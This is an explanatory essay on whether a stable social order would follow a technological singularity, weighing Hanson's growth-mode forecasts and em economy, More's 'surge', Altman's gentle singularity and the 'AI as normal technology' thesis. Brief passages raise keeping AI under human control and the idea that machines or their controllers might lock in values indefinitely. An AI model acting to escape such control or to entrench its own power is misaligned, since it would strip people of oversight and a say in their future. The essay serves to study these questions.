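# Whether a new settled order follows the technological singularity, as one followed the Industrial Revolution

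## What the question asks, and what followed the Industrial Revolution

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes far faster. Writers on the subject often compare it with the Industrial Revolution, the shift from farming and handwork to powered machinery that began in Britain in the later eighteenth century and has since spread across most of the world. Industry transformed how people lived, but the societies that emerged still had markets, states, families and jobs, and people could train for a trade or save for old age with some idea of what the savings would be worth. The question is whether a singularity would also lead to a new settled order, meaning a society whose basic arrangements change slowly enough for people to rely on them over a lifetime.

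People who expect superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, to arrive in the same year can still disagree about whether anyone will earn a wage or vote thirty years later. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines a related dispute over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do nearly all the mental work that people do) would transform society at all. It concludes that the two camps disagree less about the machines than about history, namely how far ahead a forecast can reach and what shape technological progress takes over the long run. This seems even more true of disputes about what follows superintelligence. Knowing how present systems work may help an engineer guess when superintelligence will arrive, but it helps much less in guessing what will happen to property law.

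People also disagree about how fast the change would come. In the 1990s, the economist Robin Hanson argued at length with Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularized the word "singularity". Their dispute was much more about timing than about whether superhuman minds are possible. Hanson wrote in *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998) that most people will accept the idea of such a transformation over a billion years, while Vinge expected it within a few years.

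### What counts as a singularity

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the usual mechanism in 1965, in a passage reprinted in Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The philosopher David Chalmers gives a similar account in *The Singularity*, describing a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, as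 each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one.

Good's definition concerns minds and doesn't mention wages, governments or economic growth after the explosion, so it is compatible with almost any aftermath. In 1958, before Good's definition, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled that John von Neumann had talked of accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity", after which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Von Neumann's singularity, unlike Good's explosion, ends the old order by definition, although a new one might still take its place.

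In 1998 Hanson tried to clarify the idea of a singularity by inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open argument followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Participants soon found that they were using "singularity" to mean several different things.

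The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three ideas in the term "singularity". "Verticality" means that technological progress becomes so fast that its curve on a graph looks almost upright. "Superintelligence" means that superhuman minds arrive. "Unpredictability" means that people living beforehand cannot know what comes afterwards. Vinge seemed to believe all three, and Bostrom asked which belonged to the definition. Bostrom said it would be a purely verbal question whether a singularity had occurred if the first two happened but the results were roughly what people had foreseen.

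Whether a settled order could follow depends partly on how the singularity is defined. Verticality means only that change becomes very fast, and it could slow again. If nothing else happened, a settled order could follow much as one followed the Industrial Revolution, with the same sort of people running the same sort of institutions and a lot of new equipment to absorb. Superintelligence would add participants more capable than any citizen, and a stable order would have to find a place for them even if they arrived slowly. Including unpredictability in the definition rules out an answer before anyone looks at the evidence. Bostrom disliked including it because, if nobody could know anything about the world after a singularity, nobody would have a reason to steer towards a good one. He thought some things were foreseeable, for example that economic reasoning would predict part of the behaviour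 of independent, competing agents.

In his reply, Vinge treated verticality as a plausible side effect of superintelligence and kept the prediction horizon as part of what he meant by "singularity". He had borrowed the word from general relativity, where it refers to a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description must replace it, and he denied that anything would become infinite. In the emails that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) exchanged afterwards, Vinge reduced his position to two claims. He said that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for some years, and that the progress it makes would be harder to understand than past advances. The resulting environment was "not at all specified or restricted". Hanson, who had hoped for something definite enough to test, gave up at this point and complained that Vinge seemed to mean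 only that big changes would come with superhumans. The complaint is fair, and it also means that Vinge's concept does not rule out a settled aftermath, however hard it might be to describe one in advance.

Another contributor, the writer Damien Broderick, passed on a different set of three meanings of "singularity" from the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg. In a "transcension", people become something wholly different by augmenting themselves or moving their minds into computers. An "inflection point" is the moment when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow. The "prediction horizon", or wall, is the date after which the world becomes too strange for present-day people to follow.

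Of all these meanings the inflection point is the friendliest to a settled order. Sandberg's 2009 paper writes it as an equation for the growth of knowledge:

$$X'(t) = r\,(K - X(t))\,X(t)$$

Here $X$ is what a civilisation knows at time $t$, $K$ is everything there is to know, and $r$ sets how fast knowledge grows. While $X$ is small, the bracket is nearly constant and knowledge grows almost exponentially. Growth is fastest when $X$ reaches half of $K$, then slows as the bracket shrinks and knowledge approaches $K$. A singularity in this sense is a transition, very brief by historical standards, from a pre-technological state to a maximally advanced one, after which little is left to discover. Sandberg presents the existence of such a limit as a possibility, and he notes that other forms of value might keep growing after knowledge has stopped.

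A transcension suggests the opposite answer. Some stable order might follow it, but its members would not be people in today's sense of the word. Whether that would count as people regaining a settled order depends as much on values as on facts.

By 2009 Sandberg had counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, not all of them compatible, including a shift to new forms of social organisation and a crisis caused by growing complexity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted the field into three schools and argued that their core claims support one another while their strong claims tend to conflict. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extends a smooth exponential curve past the arrival of superhuman machines and uses it to predict dates, but the curve should jump at that point if Good is right, and nobody can predict its course from there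 if Vinge is right. The term is still used loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and added that there was no single tipping point, only one long exponential. His claim is about accelerating change, so someone who holds Good's definition could reject it without disputing any facts about AI.

### Living standards before and after industrialisation

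In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser (2017) examined six measures of human welfare and power that scholars have estimated over thousands of years: life expectancy, income per head, extreme poverty, energy use per person, the capacity to make war, and the share of people living in democracies. He found that life was awful by modern standards until the Industrial Revolution, and that most of what people care about then became vastly better within a century or two. The essay began as work for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, but Muehlhauser presents it as a personal project and its conclusions as his own guesses. Estimates for distant centuries are also rough, though the change is so large that this hardly matters.

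World output per head rose roughly fourteenfold between 1820 and 2018, from about $1,100 to about $15,000 in 2011 prices, according to the Maddison Project, a database of economic historians' long-run estimates. *Inequality Among World Citizens* (François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson, 2002) estimates that 84 percent of the world's people lived in extreme poverty in 1820 and 24 percent in 1992. Life expectancy at birth was under 30 years in 1800, according to *Estimates of Regional and Global Life Expectancy, 1800–2001* (James Riley, 2005), and the United Nations now puts it at about 73. Much of that gain comes from fewer deaths in childhood, so the 1800 figure does not mean that adults typically died before 30.

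Where people lived and what work they did changed just as much. The 1851 census was the first to find more people in the towns of England and Wales than in the countryside. The United Nations' 2018 estimates put the urban share of the world's population at 30 percent in 1950 and 55 percent in 2018. For most of recorded history the great majority of people grew food, but in the richest countries almost nobody does now. *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Carolyn Dimitri, Anne Effland and Neilson Conklin, 2005) reports that farming employed 41 percent of the US workforce in 1900 and about 2 percent in 2000.

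For the comparison with a singularity, the pace of growth matters more than its total. Charles Jones (2016), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, shows that American income per head has risen by about 2 percent a year, on average, since 1870. Income fell well below this trend in the Great Depression and rose well above it in the Second World War, then returned nearly to the same line. At 2 percent, income doubles every 35 years, so an American who lived to 70 could expect to see average income quadruple. Hanson had made much the same observation in the 1998 emails, writing that rates of progress rose greatly over the last hundred thousand years until about a century ago, but had not risen much since, although computers had become enormously faster.

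The steady line describes only the leading economies. Countries that were catching up, such as Japan after 1950 and China after 1980, grew much faster for decades. Steadiness also came too late for the first three generations who lived through the Industrial Revolution to enjoy it. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, a century before Jones's series begins, and for much of that century workers' wages trailed behind output.

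### Whether the industrial order is itself settled

Industry changed people's surroundings, and people adapted, but much of human life continued. Human bodies and minds in 1950 were the same as in 1750, apart from the effects of better food and more schooling. People still married and raised children, although in smaller households. They still bought and sold things and lived under states, which had grown much larger.

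Vinge thought the comparison would fail here. In a message that Hanson (1998) passed on in *Singularity: Vinge on "horizon" v "singularity"*, Vinge wrote that the innate flexibility of the human mind could accommodate past technological horizons, but that the coming change would probably be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. If he is right, the human mind, which did the adapting last time, is among the things that change. The Industrial Revolution then offers little reassurance, because human minds remained the most capable ones throughout it.

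There is also reason to doubt that the industrial world was ever settled. Someone born in Berlin in 1870 who lived to 80 would have started life in the Kingdom of Prussia, then lived through an empire, a republic, a dictatorship, a military occupation and the partition of Germany, along with two world wars and a hyperinflation that wiped out savings. An American of the same age would have kept the same constitution throughout, but seen farming shrink from the most common occupation to a minor one.

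Low birth rates may also make the order that followed the Industrial Revolution temporary, though this would happen slowly. The United Nations' 2024 estimates put the worldwide average at about 2.25 children per woman, down from about five in the early 1960s. More than half of all countries are below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population level. A society in which each generation is smaller than the last has to change its pensions and schools, and eventually its labour market.

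People living in the order that followed the Industrial Revolution have not always felt that it was settled. Fisher and Severini recall the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 took the doubling of coal output as evidence for a general "Law of Acceleration". By 1909 he expected progress to look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams was writing about forty years into the steady 2 percent growth that Jones describes. Judging by incomes, he was wrong about the following century, and his mistake shows how hard it is to tell from the inside whether an upheaval is over.

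It is also uncertain whether the Industrial Revolution was a separate event with a before and an after. Crawford (2022) argues that accounts centred on steam and coal miss wider trends that began earlier and lasted longer. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that, on a graph of the size of the world economy against the time it takes to double, the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on the earlier trend. The page calls this analysis very crude and says it does not represent a considered view, so it is weak evidence. Still, if growth had been speeding up for millennia, the unusual feature of the industrial era is the steady growth after 1870, which has lasted only about 150 years.

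The order that followed the Industrial Revolution was settled only in a limited sense. Growth in the leading economies has been steady. People have remained workers and, with violent interruptions, subjects or citizens of states, even as particular jobs and regimes came and went. Human nature has barely changed. This is a modest standard, and it would be unfair to require a world after a singularity to be calmer than the twentieth century was.

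### The three parts of a settled order, and four views of what comes next

A settled order in this sense has three parts: the pace of growth, the place of people in work and government, and the kind of beings who live in it. One part can be stable while another changes. Germany's government collapsed repeatedly between 1914 and 1950, but its population remained human. After a singularity, growth might level off in an economy that didn't need human workers, or people might keep their votes and their pay while output kept accelerating.

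There are four competing views of what would follow the singularity. The first is that superintelligence, or something close to it, would start another era of steady growth, much faster than the industrial one, just as the industrial era followed the farming era. The second is that society would become a more complex version of the present, with people and machines working inside institutions recognisably developed from today's. The third is that life would differ in kind, because the most capable minds would no longer be human and habits formed around human limits would lose their purpose. The fourth is that the next order could be permanent, because whoever controlled the machines, or the machines themselves, might be able to lock in values and institutions for a very long time.

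## The view that a faster era of growth will follow, as industry followed farming

Robin Hanson has argued since 1998 that the next great change could begin another era of steady growth, much faster than the present one. He counts the arrivals of farming and industry as earlier singularities, and thinks that each time growth sped up enormously and then settled at the new rate. His argument is about the pace of growth, but he later drew detailed conclusions from it about work, government and the beings who would live in such an era.

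### Three eras of steady growth

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson divided the human past into long eras, which he called growth modes. Within each mode, the economy doubled at a roughly fixed interval, called the doubling time. He retold the argument for general readers in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), the source of the rounded figures below.

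| Era | Doubling time | Number of doublings | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | 9 | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | 7 | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | 10 by 2008 | about 60-fold |

The figures for hunters and farmers are based on population because nobody recorded what they produced. Before industry, almost everyone lived close to subsistence, so population soon grew when output did, and it can be used to estimate output. The economic historian Brad De Long used this link to estimate world output back to a million BC. Hanson used De Long's series, with newer population estimates for the oldest dates. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Hanson was the first to study output rather than population over such a long period.

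Most inventions have no visible effect on this record. Hanson could not attribute any short acceleration between 1950 and 2003 to a particular technology. His explanation is that an economy has so many parts that a large improvement in one improves the whole only slightly, and many small improvements add up to a smooth curve. On this account, fire, writing and the computer were ordinary events within an era. Whatever set off farming and industry was far rarer, and he admits that economists don't know exactly what it was.

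Hanson guesses that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, and that the industrial mode may depend on specialists sharing knowledge through networks such as scientific societies. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took around a century to double. He says this supports the idea only weakly.

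### How one era gives way to the next

The simplest way to join the eras is to treat each mode as a separate economy and add up their outputs. Hanson tried this first. He needed four terms for a good fit, and one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, falls between farming and industry and matches no obvious era. He preferred a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function. If $x$ is the output of the old mode and $y$ the output of the new one, total output is

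$$C = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

The power $a$ determines how abruptly one mode takes over from another. When $a$ is 1, the two outputs add up. When $a$ is very large, the total is the larger of the two, so the economy switches as soon as the new mode overtakes the old. When $a$ is close to zero, the change takes a long time. A high value means the modes are substitutes, competing to do the same thing, and a low value means they are complements, each making the other more productive.

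Differentiating the formula shows what happens to growth. If the old mode grows at the rate $g_x$ and the new one at $g_y$, the whole economy grows at

$$g = (1-w)\,g_x + w\,g_y, \qquad w = \frac{y^a}{x^a + y^a}$$

This is an average of the two rates, and the weight $w$ shifts towards the new rate as $y$ outgrows $x$.

Hanson's fit gives $a = 2.4$ for the arrival of farming and $a = 0.094$ for the arrival of industry. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming displaced hunting. Industry and farming were more complementary, since improved farming freed workers for industry and farms often adopted industrial technology. With these values, the weight of the new mode rises from a tenth to nine-tenths over about 2,400 years for farming and about 430 years for industry. The transition to farming took more years but was more abrupt relative to the pace of growth before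 it, since 2,400 years is about one percent of a hunting-era doubling time, while 430 years is nearly half of a farming-era doubling time.

On this fit, the low value for industry means that the industrial mode overtakes the farming mode only in 2020, and that the economy is still speeding up towards an eventual doubling time of 6.3 years. A correspondent found that hard to believe. Hanson replied in a March 2000 email, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, that the growth rate in the middle of a transition is only half the final rate, so the 15-year doubling time of the previous half century was consistent with the model.

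### Working the forecast through

Hanson makes his forecast by assuming that the next change will multiply the growth rate by about as much as the earlier ones did. In the 2008 article he puts the multiple between 60 and 250, starts from a doubling time of 15 years, and concludes that the economy would soon double in somewhere from a week to a month. But these figures give a range of about three weeks to three months, and the article doesn't show the working. Starting from the eventual doubling time of 6.3 years instead gives about 9 to 38 days, which comes close to explaining the gap.

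| Industrial doubling time | Divided by 60 | Divided by 144 | Divided by 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 91 days | 38 days | 22 days |
| 6.3 years | 38 days | 16 days | 9 days |

The published range roughly fits the bottom row, nine to 38 days, but that row mixes two assumptions. The 60-fold speed-up comes from dividing farming's 900 years by 15. If the true industrial figure is 6.3 years, the speed-up is about 144. Using the same industrial figure throughout, the 
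calculation gives three weeks to three months from the present pace, or nine to 16 days from the eventual one.

Hanson had done it consistently four years earlier, in an essay called *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that Finney (2004) forwarded to an email list. He wrote that industry was slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years, some 150 times faster than farming, and that the next mode would double wealth every seven to 16 days. In his 2000 paper, he had predicted a doubling time in "weeks, not years" in the May abstract and in "days, not years" in the December version. These are compatible, because the May paper already gave a range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, or nine to 16 days.

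An earlier change was bigger. When Hanson announced the first version in June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he put the next doubling time between one month and four years. The simple sum of four terms gives a range about that wide, because it includes the modest speed-ups on either side of the puzzling 58-year mode. He arrived at what he called a "remarkably precise estimate" only when he used the CES formula. The two formulas fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent. Much of the precision therefore comes from choosing the CES formula over the simple sum.

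The date of the next transition is less certain than the pace of growth after it. If eras contain similar numbers of doublings, the industrial era had already reached that number by 2008, and Hanson called the next transition overdue. Under the same assumption, his CES fit had given dates of 1976 and 1996, both already past when he wrote. To get a date in the future, he turned to animal brains, whose largest size doubled about 16 times before humans appeared. An industrial era with that many doublings would end around 2075. He concedes that brain growth isn't directly comparable with economic growth.

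The new era would arrive with little warning. In the 2004 essay, Hanson imagines a transition as gradual as the industrial one, beginning from steady growth of 6 percent a year in 2040. Growth rises in 2041 by no more than an ordinary fluctuation, then reaches 8 percent in 2042, 14 percent in 2043, 50 percent in 2044 and 500 percent in 2046.

### What could make an economy double in a month

Hanson accepts that nobody should take such numbers seriously without at least a sketch of how they could come about. His sketch starts with wages, which make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Farming, energy and transport each account for a few percent, so even a spectacular advance in one of them would change little, while replacing human labour would affect all three.

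He gives the mechanism most clearly in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a blog post written after his book on the subject. Factories can already double the stock of machines in a few weeks or months, but more machines are of little use without more workers, and people take many years to raise and train. If factories could make workers too, output would rise in proportion to capital, which economists write as $Y = AK$, where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital (artificial workers included) and $A$ is a constant. If owners reinvest a fixed share $s$ of output, and wear and tear is small, capital grows at the constant rate $sA$. This matters for the question of a settled order because, unlike a count of past doublings, it gives a reason for growth to be steady after the change.

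The mechanism needs machines only about as capable as people. Hanson doubts that Good's intelligence explosion would come first or matter as much. He sees it as one of thousands of imaginable feedback loops, whereas history has had perhaps five great jumps in growth.

Hanson's earlier paper, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), argued instead that a single new technology was unlikely to bring on very fast growth. Production needs many inputs, from land and energy to legal rulings and official permits, and whichever improves most slowly holds back the rest. Finney quoted this argument when he forwarded the 2004 essay and wondered how Hanson would reconcile the two. Part of the answer must be that artificial workers would remove the largest bottleneck, though land and slow physical processes would remain. Hanson's blog post *Flexible Law Wins* said that a new growth mode would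 quickly conflict with existing laws, and that it would first grow large in places where a few decision-makers could change them fast. That is a reason to expect an uneven transition, and perhaps a slower one. Hanson's 2000 paper also mentions his formal growth model in which machines replace most human labour. It gave doubling times of "a year or so, or even much less", which allows for doubling times of weeks but does not require them.

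### The world of *The Age of Em*

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) described in detail what the next era might be like if its workers were brain emulations. A brain emulation, or "em", is a computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. To make one, engineers would scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, then reproduce how each cell responds to signals. They would not need to understand how the mind as a whole works, which is why Hanson thought emulation was the most likely route to human-level machines.

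Ems would make up most of the population, numbering many billions and perhaps trillions. Since a good worker could be copied as easily as a file, most would be copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to the available jobs. Hanson calls the copies of one original a clan. A typical em would think about a thousand times faster than a human and work in a virtual office. A minority would have robot bodies, which would be about two millimetres tall for ems running at that speed. At any moment most ems would be "spurs", copies that exist for a few hours to do one task and then end or retire.

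Ems' wages would fall almost to what it costs to keep them running. As long as an em can earn more than the rent on its hardware, somebody has a reason to make another copy, and the copies compete until the surplus is nearly gone. Hanson points out that most humans before industry also lived near subsistence. Ems would work for half or more of their waking hours, though in beautiful virtual surroundings and without hunger or pain. In the 2008 article, he left open whether they would be slaves, free workers in debt or illegal residents, and argued that their legal status hardly affected his conclusions about wages.

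Most ems would live in a few hot, tall cities, with cooling and transport pipes filling about half the volume. Many of these cities would be city-states. Clans would provide finance, be legally responsible for their members and form political coalitions. Governments might consult decision markets, in which speculators bet on the results of proposed policies. One vote per em would work badly because ems would run at such different speeds, so Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed. He expects em society to be less democratic than today's rich countries.

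Ordinary humans would have to retire. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview with a digital economy research group, he said that humans would be collectively rich and would get richer fast. They would live far from the em cities on income from investments in the em economy, and their share of the world's wealth would shrink even as their wealth grew. In the 2004 essay, however, he warned that individuals with no income except wages could starve, and he advises everyone to acquire other assets or insurance before the transition starts. He thinks that the institutions protecting retired ems from theft could also protect humans, though a revolution might kill both.

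A reviewer for the economics website Econlib (2016) complained that only about 2 percent of Hanson's book deals with biological humans, and that its lurid language hides a forecast of immense prosperity for them. Another Econlib (2016) post said it was bizarre for Hanson to call these comfortable retirees "marginalized". Hanson's humans do keep an income, but they lose their place in work and government, and having such a place is one of the three parts of a settled order.

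He reaches these conclusions with ordinary economics. In the book's *Introduction* and opening chapters, he says that he applies today's standard science to one new assumption and tries not to be creative about it. Supply and demand still set wages, firms still compete, and ems make friends, fall in love and resent their bosses. But daily life becomes almost unrecognizable. Children are rare, a whole team can come into existence together, and an em who makes a spur asks whether the afternoon will be worth remembering, whereas a human would ask about death. Hanson also expects ems to value religion, hierarchy and hard work more than people in rich countries do now, because ems will be poor again. The second Econlib post disputes that human nature varies so much between eras, citing Shakespeare's characters, who seem at least as credible as those in modern fiction.

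The em era might last only a year or two. If the economy doubled every month, ten doublings would take ten months, and judging by earlier eras, the economy would then be ready to change again. Hanson says he doesn't know what would follow, except that physical limits must eventually end rapid growth. He calculates that even if the economy doubled only every two years, twenty doublings, more than in any human era so far, would take only forty years.

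To an em running at a thousand times human speed, though, two years would feel like two thousand. An economic doubling that took a month would last about 83 years in the em's experience, so the em could learn a trade and practise it for a whole career while the economy seemed to grow more slowly than today's. By that measure the ems would have a settled order, although for humans it would last only about two years.

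Much of this depends on emulations arriving before software reaches human ability. Hanson expected ordinary AI to be less than halfway to that level when the first ems appeared. That order looks doubtful in 2026, when AI software already does a good deal of skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain. The argument about growth is unaffected, because it requires only a cheap substitute for human workers. It is harder to assume that these workers would be humanlike, since software need not have the affections and habits that an em would inherit from its original. The first Econlib reviewer thought this would make little difference in practice, because employers would choose the most robot-like humans to copy.

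### How much weight the pattern can bear

The economic record contains only two changes of era, or three if the growth of animal brains counts as an earlier one. Hanson describes his predictions in the book as "based on poorly understood empirical regularities taken from only a few data points".

The evidence for the hunting era is especially weak. Its doubling time is based on population estimates of about 10,000 two million years ago, half a million around 750,000 BC, and about four million when farming began. The researchers whose genetic work Hanson relied on had concluded that they could not reject exponential growth, which is far from showing that it occurred. Growth in a few bursts with long lulls between them would look much the same in three estimates so far apart. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, who had also built a growth model, thought the data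 so bad that elaborate mathematics might add little to verbal argument.

Hanson's accounts of how farming arrived also disagree. In *Testing My Growth Model*, another blog post, he says that growth should have sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until about 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. He cites unexpectedly early stone-tipped spears and settlements as support. The CES fit puts most of the same change within about 2,400 years. The difference matters because he uses the suddenness of past transitions to estimate how sudden the next one would be.

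He also has no explanation for why eras should contain similar numbers of doublings. A threshold might explain why farming had to wait until there were enough hunters, but not why the next threshold should lie at a similar multiple of the economy's size. In 2008 he wrote that the similarity would hold "for some as yet unknown reason". If the similarity is a coincidence, the method gives no date for the next transition and no grounds for expecting the em era to end after a year or two.

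Hanson checked his formulas against past growth. When fitted only to data up to 1900, the simple sum predicts that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The CES formula, which he prefers, predicts a 22-fold increase. Leaving out the later data barely changes that formula's estimate of the eventual doubling time, at 6.4 years, but moves its date for the crossover to industry from 2020 to around 2060.

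Growth since 2000 also casts doubt on the CES fit. Its values imply that by about 2010 the world economy should have been doubling every 13 years or so, with the doubling time falling toward 6.3 years. World output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Those years included a severe financial crisis, and two decades are a short test of a theory that covers two million years. Still, growth slowed when it should have sped up, and the forecasts of a doubling every week or two all rely on the 6.3-year figure. Hanson's later forecast of a doubling every month or so is easier to defend, because he can get close to it from the 15-year doubling time alone.

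Hanson replies to doubters that only a fool would confidently expect every pattern to continue, but that "it strikes me as pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see". This is a good reply to anyone who assumes modern growth rates will last because they have lasted for 150 years. Farming-era growth was steady for far longer, and then it jumped. The reply helps much less in choosing between a doubling time of two weeks and one of four years. In the May 2000 version, Hanson wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a very dramatic change within a century. *A note on historical economic growth* quotes a text with "could see" instead, and the evidence supports that wording better.

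## The view that society will be a more complex version of the present

In Hanson's scenario, humans end up comfortable but idle, while other beings do the work and run the cities. Supporters of a rival view expect people to remain part of the economy and the government. They expect more machines, more wealth and more complicated institutions, but think a visitor from today could still find their way around. They disagree about nearly everything else. Some think that superintelligence is coming and that society will absorb it. Others think AI is a familiar kind of automation. A few say that the singularity already happened, in the nineteenth century. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

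### Superintelligence in a slower world

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, was one of the thirteen people who commented on Vinge's idea for Hanson in 1998. He was sure that machines would reach human-level intelligence, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow almost automatically or that everything would then change within weeks.

More observed that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists had not worked out how to raise it. Running such a mind faster would help only to a limited extent. Vinge himself had remarked that a very fast-thinking dog still couldn't play chess. According to More, enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

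His other argument holds even if the jump is sudden. A superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. It would also have to run experiments and wait for the results. A project that takes six months of thought and six months in the laboratory would still take six months if the thinking became instant. The superintelligence would therefore work mostly at the pace of the slower organisations around it, and would speed up the whole economy a little as it joined. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He pointed to business computers, which companies had used for decades before their productivity seemed to improve.

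The size of the surge would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people. In More's view, a few would hardly matter, and even millions of very fast human-level minds would bring swift improvement without a radical break. I think this is the weakest step in his argument, because slow organisations hold fast minds back only while those minds need them. If owners could copy these minds cheaply, as Hanson assumes of ems, the copies could staff their own companies and deal mostly with one another. Experiments would still take time, but decisions would no longer have to wait for slow organisations. More made an exception for a world in which advanced robotics and nanotechnology arrive before superintelligence.

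The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the thirteen, suggested that much of life might continue as before for a different reason, which is that very intelligent beings may not want to run everything. Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for president. Superintelligent machines might also occupy a niche that people don't use, much as humans and bacteria both dominate the Earth in different ways. The comparison with bacteria is only partly comforting, because it suggests that people could flourish alongside the machines and still have no say in what they do.

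The best-known recent version of this view is Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). Altman wrote that the takeoff had started and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, yet life felt much less weird than one might expect. People soon went from marvelling that a machine could write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it would write a beautiful novel. He expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He thought whole classes of jobs would disappear, but the world would get rich so quickly that it could consider policies that had been out of reach. Over a few decades, the gradual changes would amount to a new social contract.

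Altman supports this by imagining a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago, who would think that many people today have fake jobs and are playing games to entertain themselves. Altman hopes that the jobs of a thousand years from now will look just as fake to people today, and has no doubt that they will feel important to whoever does them. The example shows that work can look pointless from outside and still matter. But the jobs that would puzzle the farmer exist because somebody wants the work done and a person is the best available means of doing it, and the example gives no reason to expect that people will remain the best means.

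Altman also explains why the change should feel manageable. He says that exponential progress always looks vertical to someone looking forward and flat to someone looking back, although it is one smooth curve. This is right for growth at a fixed rate. If a quantity grows as $e^{gt}$, its growth over the next $T$ years, as a multiple of its present size, is

$$\frac{e^{g(t+T)} - e^{gt}}{e^{gt}} = e^{gT} - 1$$

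The date $t$ has dropped out, so people at every point on the curve face the same relative change and can get used to it. But elsewhere in the essay, Altman imagines robots building more robots, and researchers doing a decade's work in a year or a month. Either would raise $g$. The curve might still be smooth, but each generation would have to get used to a larger relative change than the one before.

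### AI as ordinary automation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that superintelligence is coming. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term allows for very large effects. They object to treating AI as a separate species.

The argument in *AI as Normal Technology* depends on separating invention, application and adoption. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations adopt the products and eventually rearrange their work around them. Narayanan illustrates these steps with software in slides of the same title. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the method. A code editor with AI built in is a product. Individuals who use it to make simple apps are early adopters, and extreme personalisation would come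 last, once habits and institutions have adapted.

Each step has its own speed limit, and better AI directly raises only the first. One obstacle to turning a method into a useful product is that tests of AI measure what is easy to measure. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, points out that the tasks easiest to turn into a test are the least like the complex, contextual work of a profession. Adoption can be slower still. The newsletter Understanding AI cites the economist Paul David's example of electric motors, which manufacturers could buy in the 1880s but did not use widely in factories until the 1920s. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one giant shaft, and owners gained the full benefit of small motors only after redesigning the building and the flow of work. Architects and engineers had to learn how to do this, industry by industry.

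Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and AI to divide the work between them, with a growing share of human jobs consisting of controlling AI. People would decide what the systems should do, monitor them and step in when something went wrong. Factory work changed in a similar way, as machines took over much of the lifting and shaping and people moved to operating and supervising the machines. This arrangement would preserve people's place in work and government, provided they can control systems that do the work better than they do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping AI under control doesn't seem particularly hard, and that it is possible without first solving "alignment", the problem of making an AI system's goals match people's.

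Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They say that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that the social effects of chatbots had already surprised most observers. They cite Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI soon reaches human level and then rapidly improves itself. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast of the years to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor found it eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about the social effects, as Kokotajlo conceded. This is only one forecaster's record, but it supports their belief that knowing what AI can do reveals little about how society will use it.

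The restatement also deals with the intelligence explosion, which the original essay barely discussed. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that researchers were nowhere near it, but their case doesn't depend on that. They argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the machine, so a system cannot overcome them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, at great cost, because institutions are hard to reform, and a more capable computer would not by itself have changed that.

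It follows, as the authors say, that neither an impressive new model nor a disappointing one should change anyone's mind about the thesis, because the evidence has to come from adoption. They admit that many readers find the thesis almost tautological. This is a weakness as well as a strength, because a claim consistent with any laboratory result gives little guidance about which results would matter.

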